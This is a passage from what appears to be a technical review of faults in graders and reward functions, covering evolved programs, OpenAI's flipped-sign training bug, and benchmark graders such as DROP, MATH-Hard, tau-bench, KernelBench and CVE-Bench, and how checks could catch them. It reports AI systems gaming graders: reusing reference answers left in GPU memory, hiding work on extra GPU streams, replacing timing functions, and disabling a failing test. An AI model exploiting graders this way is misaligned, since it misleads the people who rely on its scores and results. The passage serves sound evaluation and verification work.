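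Checking that the force stayed below its limit would have missed this bug, because zero is below the limit. A property-based test could instead require the recorded forces to account for the energy that the aircraft lost. The system had to stop aircraft with up to 88.1 million joules of energy within 335 metres, and dividing the energy by the distance gives an average force of at least 263,000 newtons for the most energetic ones. An aircraft that stopped without any recorded force would fail the test, even if the tester hadn't thought of overflow. Differential testing looks less promising. Feldt's published experiment used a simulator ported from C to Java, so there were two versions to compare, but they would probably have overflowed together if both used the same formula and number format.

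Karl Sims, who published his work on evolving virtual creatures in 1994, had to patch two flaws in his simulator. The first was in its numerical integration, which used Euler's method. This method advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The energy of a weight bouncing on a spring should stay constant, but the simplest version of the method multiplies it by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. An oscillation ten times as fast therefore produces a hundred times the error per step. The simulator worked well for typical motion, but some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added up to free energy, and they moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. Jumping creatures exploited the second flaw, a bug in the collision code that launched them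 into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search converged on robots with only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected any contact. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong force, and these pushes made the robots vibrate across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

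In both projects, people could notice the problem because the creatures moved strangely. A test could have checked for it by simulating each creature twice, halving the time step on the second run, and requiring the creature to travel nearly the same distance both times. This metamorphic relation would probably have exposed the soft-robot fault quickly, provided the generator included very small bodies. Sims's collision bug occurred only when two corners met in a particular way, which a random generator might have taken a long time to produce.

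William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms on the same point, a case the model did not handle. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had not caught the edge case. The physicists patched the model to prevent overlapping atoms, then ended the collaboration when the next results violated another physical law.

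Property-based testing tools often try equal values and zeros, so such a tool would probably have put two atoms in the same place early on. A physicist could also easily write the rule that atoms very close together must have a high energy. That rule would not have covered the second violation, so the physicists would have needed another rule, and perhaps more after it.

### Programs that got around their tests

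GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, with a fitness function that counts the tests each candidate passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a buggy sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. The sorting grader has the same specification gap, and the same rule would expose it.

In another GenProg experiment, the tests compared each program's output with a target stored in a text file. After several generations, many candidates suddenly earned perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and because the test code awarded a perfect score when the files were missing, the other candidates got perfect scores too.

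This case combines a trust boundary failure with an implementation bug. Making the files read-only would have prevented the trust boundary failure. A single test that removed a target file and checked that the score was not perfect would have found the bug, but a tester who thought the program's output was the grader's only input would have had no reason to write it.

GenProg also produced programs that slept forever. The fitness function limited processor time to stop runaway programs, and a sleeping program uses none. A limit on elapsed time stops these programs too. A static analysis pattern rule could have helped by flagging any code that launches a program without such a limit.

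Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually solved all three problems. GenProg was still useful despite the faults. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, its creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe its main impact as an existence proof that a program can generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

None of these faults made the scoring program crash, so fuzzing without assertions would have missed them. Fuzzing would have worked better on the programs that students wrote for a 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, which played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.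 A fuzzer that supplied very large coordinates would have caused the same crashes.

### A flipped sign at OpenAI

The best-known case from language models dates from 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a given style, such as with positive sentiment. People compared several continuations, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the training code combined its score with a penalty:

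R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the learned score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's output close to normal text. Without it, the model could earn high scores with incoherent text.

One night a refactoring, which is a rewrite meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, flipped the sign of the reward. If it had simply negated the whole formula, the penalty would have become a bonus for unlikely text, and the model would have produced gibberish. But Ziegler and colleagues explain that the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model continued to write natural language. The two flips make sense together if the code changed the sign inside the formula and then negated the total:

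−(r + β log(π / ρ)) = −r − β log(π / ρ)

The penalty is correct, and only the learned score is reversed. This reconstruction follows a video script about the incident that a user called Writer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Writer notes that OpenAI never revealed the exact details and suggests a single deleted minus sign as a plausible cause.

Suppose the penalty is 0.5. A continuation with a learned score of 2 should receive 1.5, but the faulty code gives it −2.5. One with a learned score of −2 should receive −2.5 but gets 1.5. The instructions told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. According to Writer, they then fixed the code and trained new models. Ziegler and colleagues suggest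 that letting any rater halt the training could have prevented the outcome, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

A check before training would have been even better, and this bug seems easy to catch. A type checker would not have helped, because a negated number has the same type as the original. Differential testing would have revealed the change on almost any single input, since a refactoring always leaves an old version to compare with the new one. So would a property-based test that required R to rise whenever r rises and the other values stay the same. But a test that checked only whether unusual text lowers the reward would have passed, because that half of the formula still worked.

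### A boat race with no bug

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a failure in which the scoring code worked as written. In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained a model on the score, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The model found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

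This is a specification gap, so a proof that each target adds the right number of points would not have prevented the circling. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind in 2020, treat the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. They note that such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives every position a value, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards each move by the change in that value. The rewards for a full circle then add up to zero because the boat ends where it started, whereas reappearing targets give it more points each time round.

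A property-based test could check that closed loops earn nothing, if someone thought of that rule. Comparing score with progress around the course might have been more useful, since it requires only a suspicion that the two could differ. The comparison would still need runs in which they did differ, and human players trying to win the race seldom produce them. OpenAI instead proposed learning from human demonstrations, using human feedback on whole runs, and training on many similar games.

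### Stories as evidence

Optimisation can find a bug that people have missed, as a well-documented case from the Atari game Q\*bert shows. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a player that completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game failed to advance and kept awarding points. The best score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, and even developers who had worked on a version of it did not know about the bug.

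Feldt put this ability to practical use in his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), which presents a tool that uses evolutionary search to propose test cases to a programmer. In a case study, the tool found tests that revealed faults in both a program and its specification.

These anecdotes cannot be used to estimate how common such bugs are. Lehman and colleagues asked for them on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a set of "greatest hits", but nobody counted the projects that had nothing to report. They conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, but suggest a survey to measure how often researchers experience it.

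Bugs with obvious effects are also more likely to be reported. In 1996, after a change to a robot-arm simulator, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen found that evolution took five times as long as before. The arm's main motor was not working, and the evolved controllers were turning the robot by whipping its elbow round. They might never have investigated if the bug had slowed the search by only a tenth.

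An optimiser may also fail to exploit an existing bug. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study reward hacking. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the group reports that reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking than expected, possibly because the Qwen 3 models it trained tend not to carry the behaviour from one problem to another.

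It is even harder to say whether the people involved would have used a checking tool well. Knowing the bug makes it easier to choose the right rule, but Charles Ofria, who studied evolving computer programs that copy themselves, had trouble even after he knew what was going wrong. He wanted to remove any mutation that made a program copy itself faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test's fixed inputs. Ofria then drew the inputs at random, as in the normal environment. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

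## Case reports from language-model graders

Most of the simulator bugs rewarded bad solutions, but graders for language models have often rejected good ones, because they have to find an answer in free text and there are many ways to write it. Nearly all the published cases come from benchmarks, where outsiders can see the scores and sometimes the answers behind them.

### Text normalisation in DROP

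DROP is a reading test in which a model takes facts from a paragraph and counts or sorts them. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, added it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that has since closed. The ranking ran DROP through EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a program that runs many benchmarks in a uniform way. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on the other benchmarks. *Open LLM Leaderboard*, Hugging Face's blog post on the investigation, traces the low scores to two faults.

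The grader turns the model's answer and the reference into two collections of words and measures their overlap with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer.

Suppose the reference answer is 10, and the model writes 10, two line breaks, and then "Passage:" followed by more text. The grader first splits the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars, but not at line breaks, so "10" and "Passage:" stay together as one piece. It then removes punctuation and converts each piece that is a number to a standard form, which turns the reference into "10.0". The model's piece is not a number, so its "10" stays as it is. A later step separates the words at the line break, but "10" doesn't match "10.0", so the right answer scores 0.

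The second fault was in the rule for ending an answer. The harness cut off each answer at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12. Zeno, an outside team that joined the investigation, examined five models and found that none got any decimal answer right. Other answers ran too long. The prompt contained worked examples, and the better models imitated them by answering, then inventing the next question and continuing until they produced a full stop. Models that were better at following the format therefore lost more, because the extra words lowered their F1 scores. One correct word followed by nine others has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of only 0.18.

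Hugging Face tried a partial repair by cutting the stored answers at the first line break. The new scores agreed well with the other benchmarks, but the cut could not restore the missing decimals. The company estimated that a full repair would require rerunning more than half of the examples, and it removed DROP from the ranking instead.

Differential testing against the official DROP code would have found nothing, because EleutherAI's version followed that code closely and shared its faults. A property-based test would have done better. It could add a line break and more text to each reference answer and require the score to stay above zero. An even simpler check would have exposed the decimal fault, since searching the reference answers for the stop character would have turned up every decimal in the dataset.

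### Answer extraction and Math-Verify

The same leaderboard later had a similar problem grading mathematics. Its MATH-Hard test had 1,324 problems, and the grader relied on each response ending with a fixed sentence: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grader took the answer from that sentence, converted it to a formula with the symbolic algebra library SymPy, and compared it with the reference answer.

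Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of a grader failing at answer extraction, parsing and comparison. The grader found no answer in a response that ended "So it's 1/9", or in many that put the result in a box, as mathematics datasets usually do. It could not parse percentages, intervals or matrices, and it parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. If the reference answer went through the same parser, it would also have become 0, and any other equation ending in "= 0" would have matched it. The comparison step treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3, and "k = 1" as different from 1.

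Hugging Face replaced the grader with Math-Verify by changing three lines of code, then rescored all 3,751 models. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points. Gains varied widely between model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in a box. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. In the overall ranking, which combined several benchmarks, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

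The number of points a model lost to this error depended on its writing style, so the ranking partly measured whether a model copied a sentence from the prompt. A uniform loss would not have changed the order. The misread equation is a bug regardless of what the benchmark is meant to test. One could defend the extraction rule as a test of following instructions, in which case it worked as intended. Hugging Face held that a mathematics benchmark should measure mathematics, which makes the rule a specification gap.

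Hugging Face gives no hand-checked error rate for the new verdicts, so some of the gain could come from wrong answers that Math-Verify's looser comparison accepts.

Users noticed the problem long before the repair. In July 2024, *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (invalid-access, 2024) included a screenshot in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a strong model at the time, scored 2.72, and another user suspected a parsing error. Hugging Face says it discovered the fault when it looked into Qwen models, which had scored far below their developers' published results. A metamorphic test could have found it without running any model. The tester writes each reference answer in several equivalent ways, such as boxed, as a decimal or after "k =", and checks that the grader gives the same verdict each time.

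### Number comparison in CORE-Bench

In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce particular results from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in late 2025. The score later rose to 95%, which Anthropic attributes to bug fixes and a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. One bug was in the grader, which rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

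*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, reports that the new scaffold alone raised the score from 42% to 78%, and that corrections to the grading then raised it to 95%. The corrections therefore account for 17 of the 53 points gained.

To allow for rounding and random variation, the developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs, the standard formula gives

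mean ± 4.97 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the code gives the same result every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent that rounds the result, or whose computer differs in the last decimal place, then falls outside it. The formula can also be too generous. Three accuracies of 90, 92 and 94% have s = 2, so the grader would accept anything from about 82 to 102%.

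The instructions for other tasks had more than one valid reading. In all, the developers checked eight of Opus 4.5's rejected answers by hand and accepted them, and they dropped a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The 95% score therefore depends partly on human judgment and isn't directly comparable with the scores that the automatic grader gave to other models.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found the errors. The developers had missed them partly because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was new, and a grader can wrongly reject an answer only if the answer is correct. If the faulty tasks were no harder than the others, the errors that lowered Opus 4.5's score by 17 points would have lowered the score of an agent that solved 20% of the tasks by fewer than four. A property-based test could find such errors without a strong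 agent by rounding each expected result to a sensible number of digits and checking that the grader accepts it.

Anthropic describes another comparison fault, in a benchmark by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Some tasks told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that aimed for the stated target failed, and models that ignored it did better. A test with a score exactly at the threshold would expose the fault.

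### Passing by doing nothing in tau-bench

Tau-bench tests agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. After each conversation, the grader compares the database with its expected state, and for some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for certain text. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, which leaves the database unchanged.

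An agent that never responds also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. A second trivial agent printed everything in the database, so its output contained any text the grader looked for. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.

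Repeating the tasks doesn't help. A common measure of reliability counts a task only if the agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. A real agent's score falls as the number of attempts grows, while the score of the agent that does nothing stays at 38%.

The grader worked as intended, so this is a specification gap. The error is smaller than 38 points for a capable agent, because an agent that reads the ticket rules and refuses passes the same tasks honestly. The grader doesn't distinguish that agent from a trivial one. Requiring the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal could separate them, but Anthropic warns that graders that prescribe particular steps tend to penalize valid approaches nobody foresaw. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers at least publish a trivial agent's score next to the others.

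A grader that compares final states can also fail good work. In tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. According to Anthropic, the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

### Answers left in memory in KernelBench

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, a model receives a working but slow PyTorch version of an operation and must write a faster kernel. The grader runs both on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance, and compares the running times.

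The original grader ran the reference first, in the same process. When a program has finished with a block of GPU memory, PyTorch keeps the block and may reuse it for the program's next request of the same size, without erasing it. A kernel that requested space for its output could receive the block that still held the reference answer. If the kernel wrote nothing there, the grader still found the right answer and recorded a very short runtime. I consider this a failure of the trust boundary, because the grader treated the contents of that memory as the kernel's own work.

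METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, published on 14 February 2025, reports one such result. The result was far too fast, so the researchers inspected the code by hand, attributed the speed to reused memory, and discarded the result. Six days later, the Japanese company Sakana AI published a system that wrote kernels with language models and evolutionary search. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the system succeeded, and 50 times or more on some operations. They also released over 17,000 kernels that had passed the correctness check.

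That release let a Twitter user examine some of the kernels and find that the system had avoided the check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Within days, Sakana confirmed in a statement that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Sakana didn't explain the mechanism in the statement, but Zhu and colleagues, citing Sakana's report, describe reference answers left in GPU memory.

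Nobody has published how much this fault alone added to Sakana's results. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Those flaws were mostly in the tasks themselves, so the drop does not measure the effect of the memory fault.

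The simplest repair is to run the model's kernel before the reference, so that there is no answer in memory to pick up. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kevin*, where they trained a model on KernelBench. The same idea can be used to test the grader, by scoring each kernel with the reference first and again with the reference last, and requiring the same verdict. An even simpler test is to submit a kernel that does nothing and require it to fail.

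### Other faults in KernelBench

Some KernelBench tasks accepted wrong kernels because they gave the same output as correct ones on the test inputs. One task subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a kernel that simply returns zeros passes. METR removed 45 of 250 tasks for this and related reasons. A property-based test could have flagged many of them by requiring the reference output to change when the input does.

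The grader also varied only the numbers in the inputs, never their shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests, checked the tests by hand, and ran them on Sakana's kernels. They concluded that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. Whether all of those kernels were wrong depends on the specification. METR points out that some real programs use only one shape, so a kernel that works for that shape is good enough for them. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes a formal language for such specifications, takes the stricter view that a kernel must agree with the reference for every shape in its declared class. It also acknowledges that such contracts do not eliminate reward hacking.

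Another fault was that the grader timed only one of the GPU's streams, which are queues of tasks that a GPU can work on simultaneously. During the training run that *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes, the model learned to create additional streams, and the grader reported an 18-fold speedup although the computation was no faster. METR had already discarded 17 solutions that used streams because it couldn't time them reliably.

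The maintainers responded with a check that doesn't require knowing the correct output. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how to calculate the least time the hardware needs to do the work. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so a kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds must have skipped some of them. This check would catch a kernel that does nothing, provided the full computation takes noticeably longer than starting a kernel, but it would miss one that skips only part of the work and stays above the minimum time. The maintainers say new exploits appear whenever they patch the known ones, and they advise inspecting any high-scoring kernel.

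Baronio and colleagues used a crude form of static analysis. Their models sometimes wrote kernels that fell back on the PyTorch reference when the kernel's own code failed, so they gave zero reward to any submission containing the words `try` or `except`. The rule also rejects legitimate kernels that handle errors properly, but a model in training can learn to leave those words out.

A more recent benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), combines checks at run time with static analysis by a language model. Together they rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common offence, found in 259 kernels, was calculating at a lower precision than the task required and converting the result back. Another 134 replaced the functions that measured their running time.

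### Grader gaming in government tests

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its earlier evaluations for reward hacking, which it calls grader gaming. A language model read the transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case.

Several cases came from CVE-Bench, in which an agent must attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. The grader checks only for the effect of the attack, such as the server going offline. GPT-4o took one server offline by overwhelming it with data, without using the vulnerability. Several models found such workarounds, often on the same tasks. A metamorphic test could detect them by repeating each successful attack on a server without the vulnerability. If the attack still works, the agent has not shown that it can exploit the vulnerability.

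Zhu and colleagues found two more faults in CVE-Bench and helped repair them. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a delay command in the database log without checking that the database had executed it, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another, the agent could directly contact a server that only the attacked application should have been able to reach. The researchers became suspicious because agents passed that check in every trial run.

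CAISI also examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to real programming problems. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks without a proper fix, in one case by disabling the failing check described in the bug report. The transcript tool found no such cases for the four other models, though CAISI warns that the tool may have missed some. The grader enforces a trust boundary by restoring the original test files before it runs them, so all attempts to edit the tests failed.

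### How people found the faults

The last column of the table is again a judgement in hindsight.

| Fault | Class | Wrong verdicts | How people found it | What could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP: a line break stops numbers from matching | Implementation bug | False negatives | Odd scores | Property-based testing: text after a line break does not reduce the score to zero |
| DROP: answers end at the decimal point | Implementation bug | False negatives | Odd scores, then a closer look at five models | A search of the reference answers for the stop character |
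| MATH-Hard: the grader cannot read common answer formats | Specification gap and implementation bugs | Mostly false negatives | Outside users and odd scores | Property-based testing: equivalent forms get the same verdict; differential testing with a second parser |
| CORE-Bench: the tolerance shrinks to zero | Implementation bug | False negatives | An outside researcher | Property-based testing: correctly rounded results pass |
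| Agents must exceed a target they were told to reach | Implementation bug | False negatives | Not reported | A test with a score exactly at the target |
| Tau-bench: doing nothing passes | Specification gap | False positives | An audit with a checklist | Running an agent that does nothing |
| KernelBench and Sakana: the answer remains in memory | Trust boundary failure | False positives | Odd speed and manual inspection; an outside user | Running a kernel that does nothing; differential testing with the order reversed |
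| KernelBench: inputs do not affect the output | Specification gap | False positives | A review of the tasks | Property-based testing: different inputs give different outputs |
| KernelBench: the clock misses some of the work | Trust boundary failure | Inflated speeds | Manual inspection | Static analysis: flag additional streams; a rule based on hardware limits |
| CVE-Bench: the effect counts without the vulnerability | Specification gap | False positives | A language model reading transcripts, with human checks | Property-based testing: the attack fails on a server without the vulnerability |

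No one reports finding any of these faults by running a conventional verification tool on the grader. People mostly found them by noticing an implausible score or by reading what the models had written. Automated tools helped at CAISI and in *SOL-ExecBench*, but they examined the models' work, so they could find a fault only after a model had exploited it.

Two easy tests would have exposed most of the faults: submitting a correct answer in a form the grader's developer did not anticipate, and submitting something that does no work. Anthropic recommends running the reference solution, but this is a weaker check than the first test because the reference answer is already in the form the grader expects. CORE-Bench's grader accepts 96.124991… written exactly that way, and DROP's accepts a bare "10", so someone still has to think of rounding the number or adding a line break to find the faults.

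Published cases consist almost entirely of bugs that got past whatever checks there were, because bugs that a developer's tests catch before release usually go unreported. These cases therefore don't show that verification tools are ineffective on graders. The reports seldom describe what checks were in place.

Like the simulator stories, these cases over-represent errors too large to overlook, such as Qwen's low mathematics scores and METR's impossibly fast kernel. Readers also can't tell from the table whether false negatives are more common than false positives, because model developers have more reason to investigate a score that is too low, as Anthropic's researcher did with CORE-Bench, than one that is too high.

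Private reward code has no outside users to publicly report odd scores. Only the *Kevin* and *CUDA-L1* cases come from training runs, and both teams had taken their grader from a public benchmark that other people were already checking for faults.

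## Experiments that run checking tools against known bugs

Unlike case reports, experiments with planted bugs can measure what share of the bugs a checking tool finds. But planted bugs may be easier to find than those programmers make by accident.

### Fuzzing faulty graders

Ray ran the most direct test of this kind on graders. For each of three types of task, Ray wrote one buggy grader and one stricter grader. The mathematics tasks were simple arithmetic. The JSON tasks required tool calls, which are records that name a function and its arguments, for example to send an email. The programming tasks required short Python functions, such as one that reverses a string.

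A fuzzer filled in templates to produce outputs, most of them wrong in a known way. For example, a mathematics answer might mention the right number and then end with a different one, a tool call might repeat a key, or a program might print the expected result without returning it. Both graders scored every output, and Ray compared their verdicts with the fuzzer's labels. Ray repeated this with ten random seeds, each drawing a different sample from a larger pool.

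The faulty graders had average false-positive rates of 0.832 for mathematics, 0.869 for JSON and 0.557 for code. The strict graders accepted no wrong outputs. Ray also added checks to each faulty grader one at a time, counting the wrong outputs it still accepted.

| Grader | Version | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number it finds | 100 of 120 |
| | + requires a marked final answer | 28 |
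| | + rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| | + compares numbers strictly | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | Looks only for the required keys | 437 of 500 |
| | + checks the function's name | 374 |
| | + checks the arguments' values | 187 |
| | + rejects extra keys | 124 |
| | + rejects repeated keys | 62 |
| | + rejects text around the record | 0 |
| Code | Accepts printed output | 55 of 100 |
| | + requires the right return value | 26 |
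| | + runs hidden tests | 0 |
| | + checks the function's name | 0 |
| | + sets a time limit | 0 |

In the JSON experiment, Ray lists eight ways of corrupting a tool call, which would mean 62.5 cases each if the 500 cases were split evenly. Four of the five checks removed 62 or 63 cases, and the check on argument values removed 187, about three times as many. Each check therefore seems to have removed one or more whole categories, and the original grader seems to have accepted seven of the eight. That would give a false-positive rate of 0.875, close to the reported 0.869. The rate depends on the list of corruptions, so it doesn't predict how often a model in training would hit one of these bugs.

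The last two checks Ray added to the code grader removed no programs, because the hidden tests had already rejected all the remaining ones. Such checks may still be useful. A time limit would seldom reduce the number of programs that earn a reward, because a program that never finishes usually makes the grader hang instead of earning one.

The strict graders' perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the JSON and code samples contained no correct outputs. A grader that rejected everything would have done equally well on them. Ray partly filled this gap by testing graders on 20 programs, four correct and 16 wrong, in the style of HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems. The faulty grader accepted all 20, and the strict one accepted only the four correct ones. But Ray wrote the bugs, the templates and the strict graders, so their perfect record mainly confirms that Ray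 fixed the planted bugs.

### Existing graders and the search for exploits

Ray also ran the method on other people's code. Math-Verify, the library that Hugging Face adopted for its leaderboard, scored 100 mathematics outputs from the fuzzer. It accepted all 40 right answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. The 10 wrong answers it accepted all came from one template, in which the right number appears somewhere in the prose but not as a marked final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with the strict grader's contract. A developer who wants to give credit for any response containing the right number might not call it a bug.

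A second grader, built on the SymPy algebra library, accepted the same 40 right answers and none of the wrong ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. Since it accepted every right answer, the 24 outputs it couldn't parse must all have been wrong, and it rejected them without comparing anything. Ray advises reporting how many outputs a grader can parse alongside its error rates.

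In the experiment, jsonschema, a library that checks the structure of JSON records, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how well jsonschema checks tool calls.

Next, Ray measured how quickly a search could find an exploit if it saw only the faulty grader's scores. In 100 trials on each task, it found one within two queries 94 times for mathematics and 98 times for JSON, and within four queries every time. Blind luck would do about as well. If a share p of the templates are exploits, the chance that two random draws include at least one is

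1 − (1 − p)²

The JSON grader has a false-positive rate of 0.869, so two random draws have a 0.983 chance of turning up at least one false positive. The search is this fast because Ray put many exploits into the pool. A bug that affects one output in ten thousand would need about 6,900 random draws for an even chance of turning up.

Ray also ran two simple optimisers to see what happens after the first exploit. The first kept the highest-scoring templates and mutated them. The second was a minimal form of reinforcement learning that adjusted one number for each template. With the faulty mathematics grader, the first optimiser reached an average reward of 0.967, but the strict grader accepted only 15.4% of its final answers. When the strict grader supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.762 and the strict grader accepted 76.2% of the final answers. The second optimiser gave similar results.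 Neither used a neural network, and Ray does not claim that the rates would carry over to training a language model.

### Extra tests for programs that had already passed

Models also make mistakes that nobody planted, and a grader's tests miss some of them. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) looked for such mistakes in solutions that 26 models of that period had written for HumanEval, which has 164 problems with an average of 9.6 tests each.

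The EvalPlus tool combines fuzzing with differential testing. For each problem, ChatGPT read the reference solution and suggested about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then changed these inputs according to their type, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about a thousand more. It ran the model's program and the reference solution on every input and rejected the program if any outputs differed. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averaged 764 tests per problem.

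Some generated inputs were invalid for the problem being tested. If a problem covers only positive numbers, a correct program may do anything with −1, so comparing its output with the reference solution's could wrongly fail it. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input rules by hand for 83 of the problems, and EvalPlus discarded any input that broke them.

With the extra tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. At one program per problem, 145 programs passed the original tests and 125 passed the extended ones, so the original tests had accepted 20 wrong programs, or 14% of those that passed. The extra tests also rejected 16 of the 120 ChatGPT programs that had passed. One of these was supposed to return the items that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, but its outputs on the original test inputs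 happened to be sorted. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher on the extended ones.

EvalPlus relies on the reference solutions being correct, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and compared the new versions with the old. They found 18 defects in the originals: ten solutions had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One defective solution was meant to check whether a date is valid, but it lacked a pair of brackets. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the solution rejected the 31st of every month, and none of the original tests had exposed the error.

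The researchers then tried to shrink the test suite, which also let them compare planted bugs with natural ones. They selected small sets of tests in several ways and recorded how many programs still passed. One method was mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤, and checks whether any of the tests fail. Each changed program is called a mutant, and a test that fails on a mutant is said to kill it.

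The full suite rejected 20 of GPT-4's 145 accepted programs. A small set of tests that ran the same branches of the reference solutions as the full suite rejected only four of them. A set that caught the same mutants (programs with planted bugs) rejected nine, and a set that caught the same wrong programs from other models rejected 16. Selecting tests by planted bugs therefore worked better than selecting them by branches run, but it still missed 11 of the 20 wrong programs. The selected sets all averaged between 11 and 14 tests per problem, so their size explains little of the difference.

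### Planting bugs that the tests miss

The EvalPlus developers later extended MBPP, a second set of Python problems. Their version covers 378 problems and has 35 times as many tests as the original, which has three per problem. Adding tests does not help where an existing test is wrong. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) points out an MBPP test that expects a function for recognising empty dictionaries to return true for a list whose first item contains two numbers.

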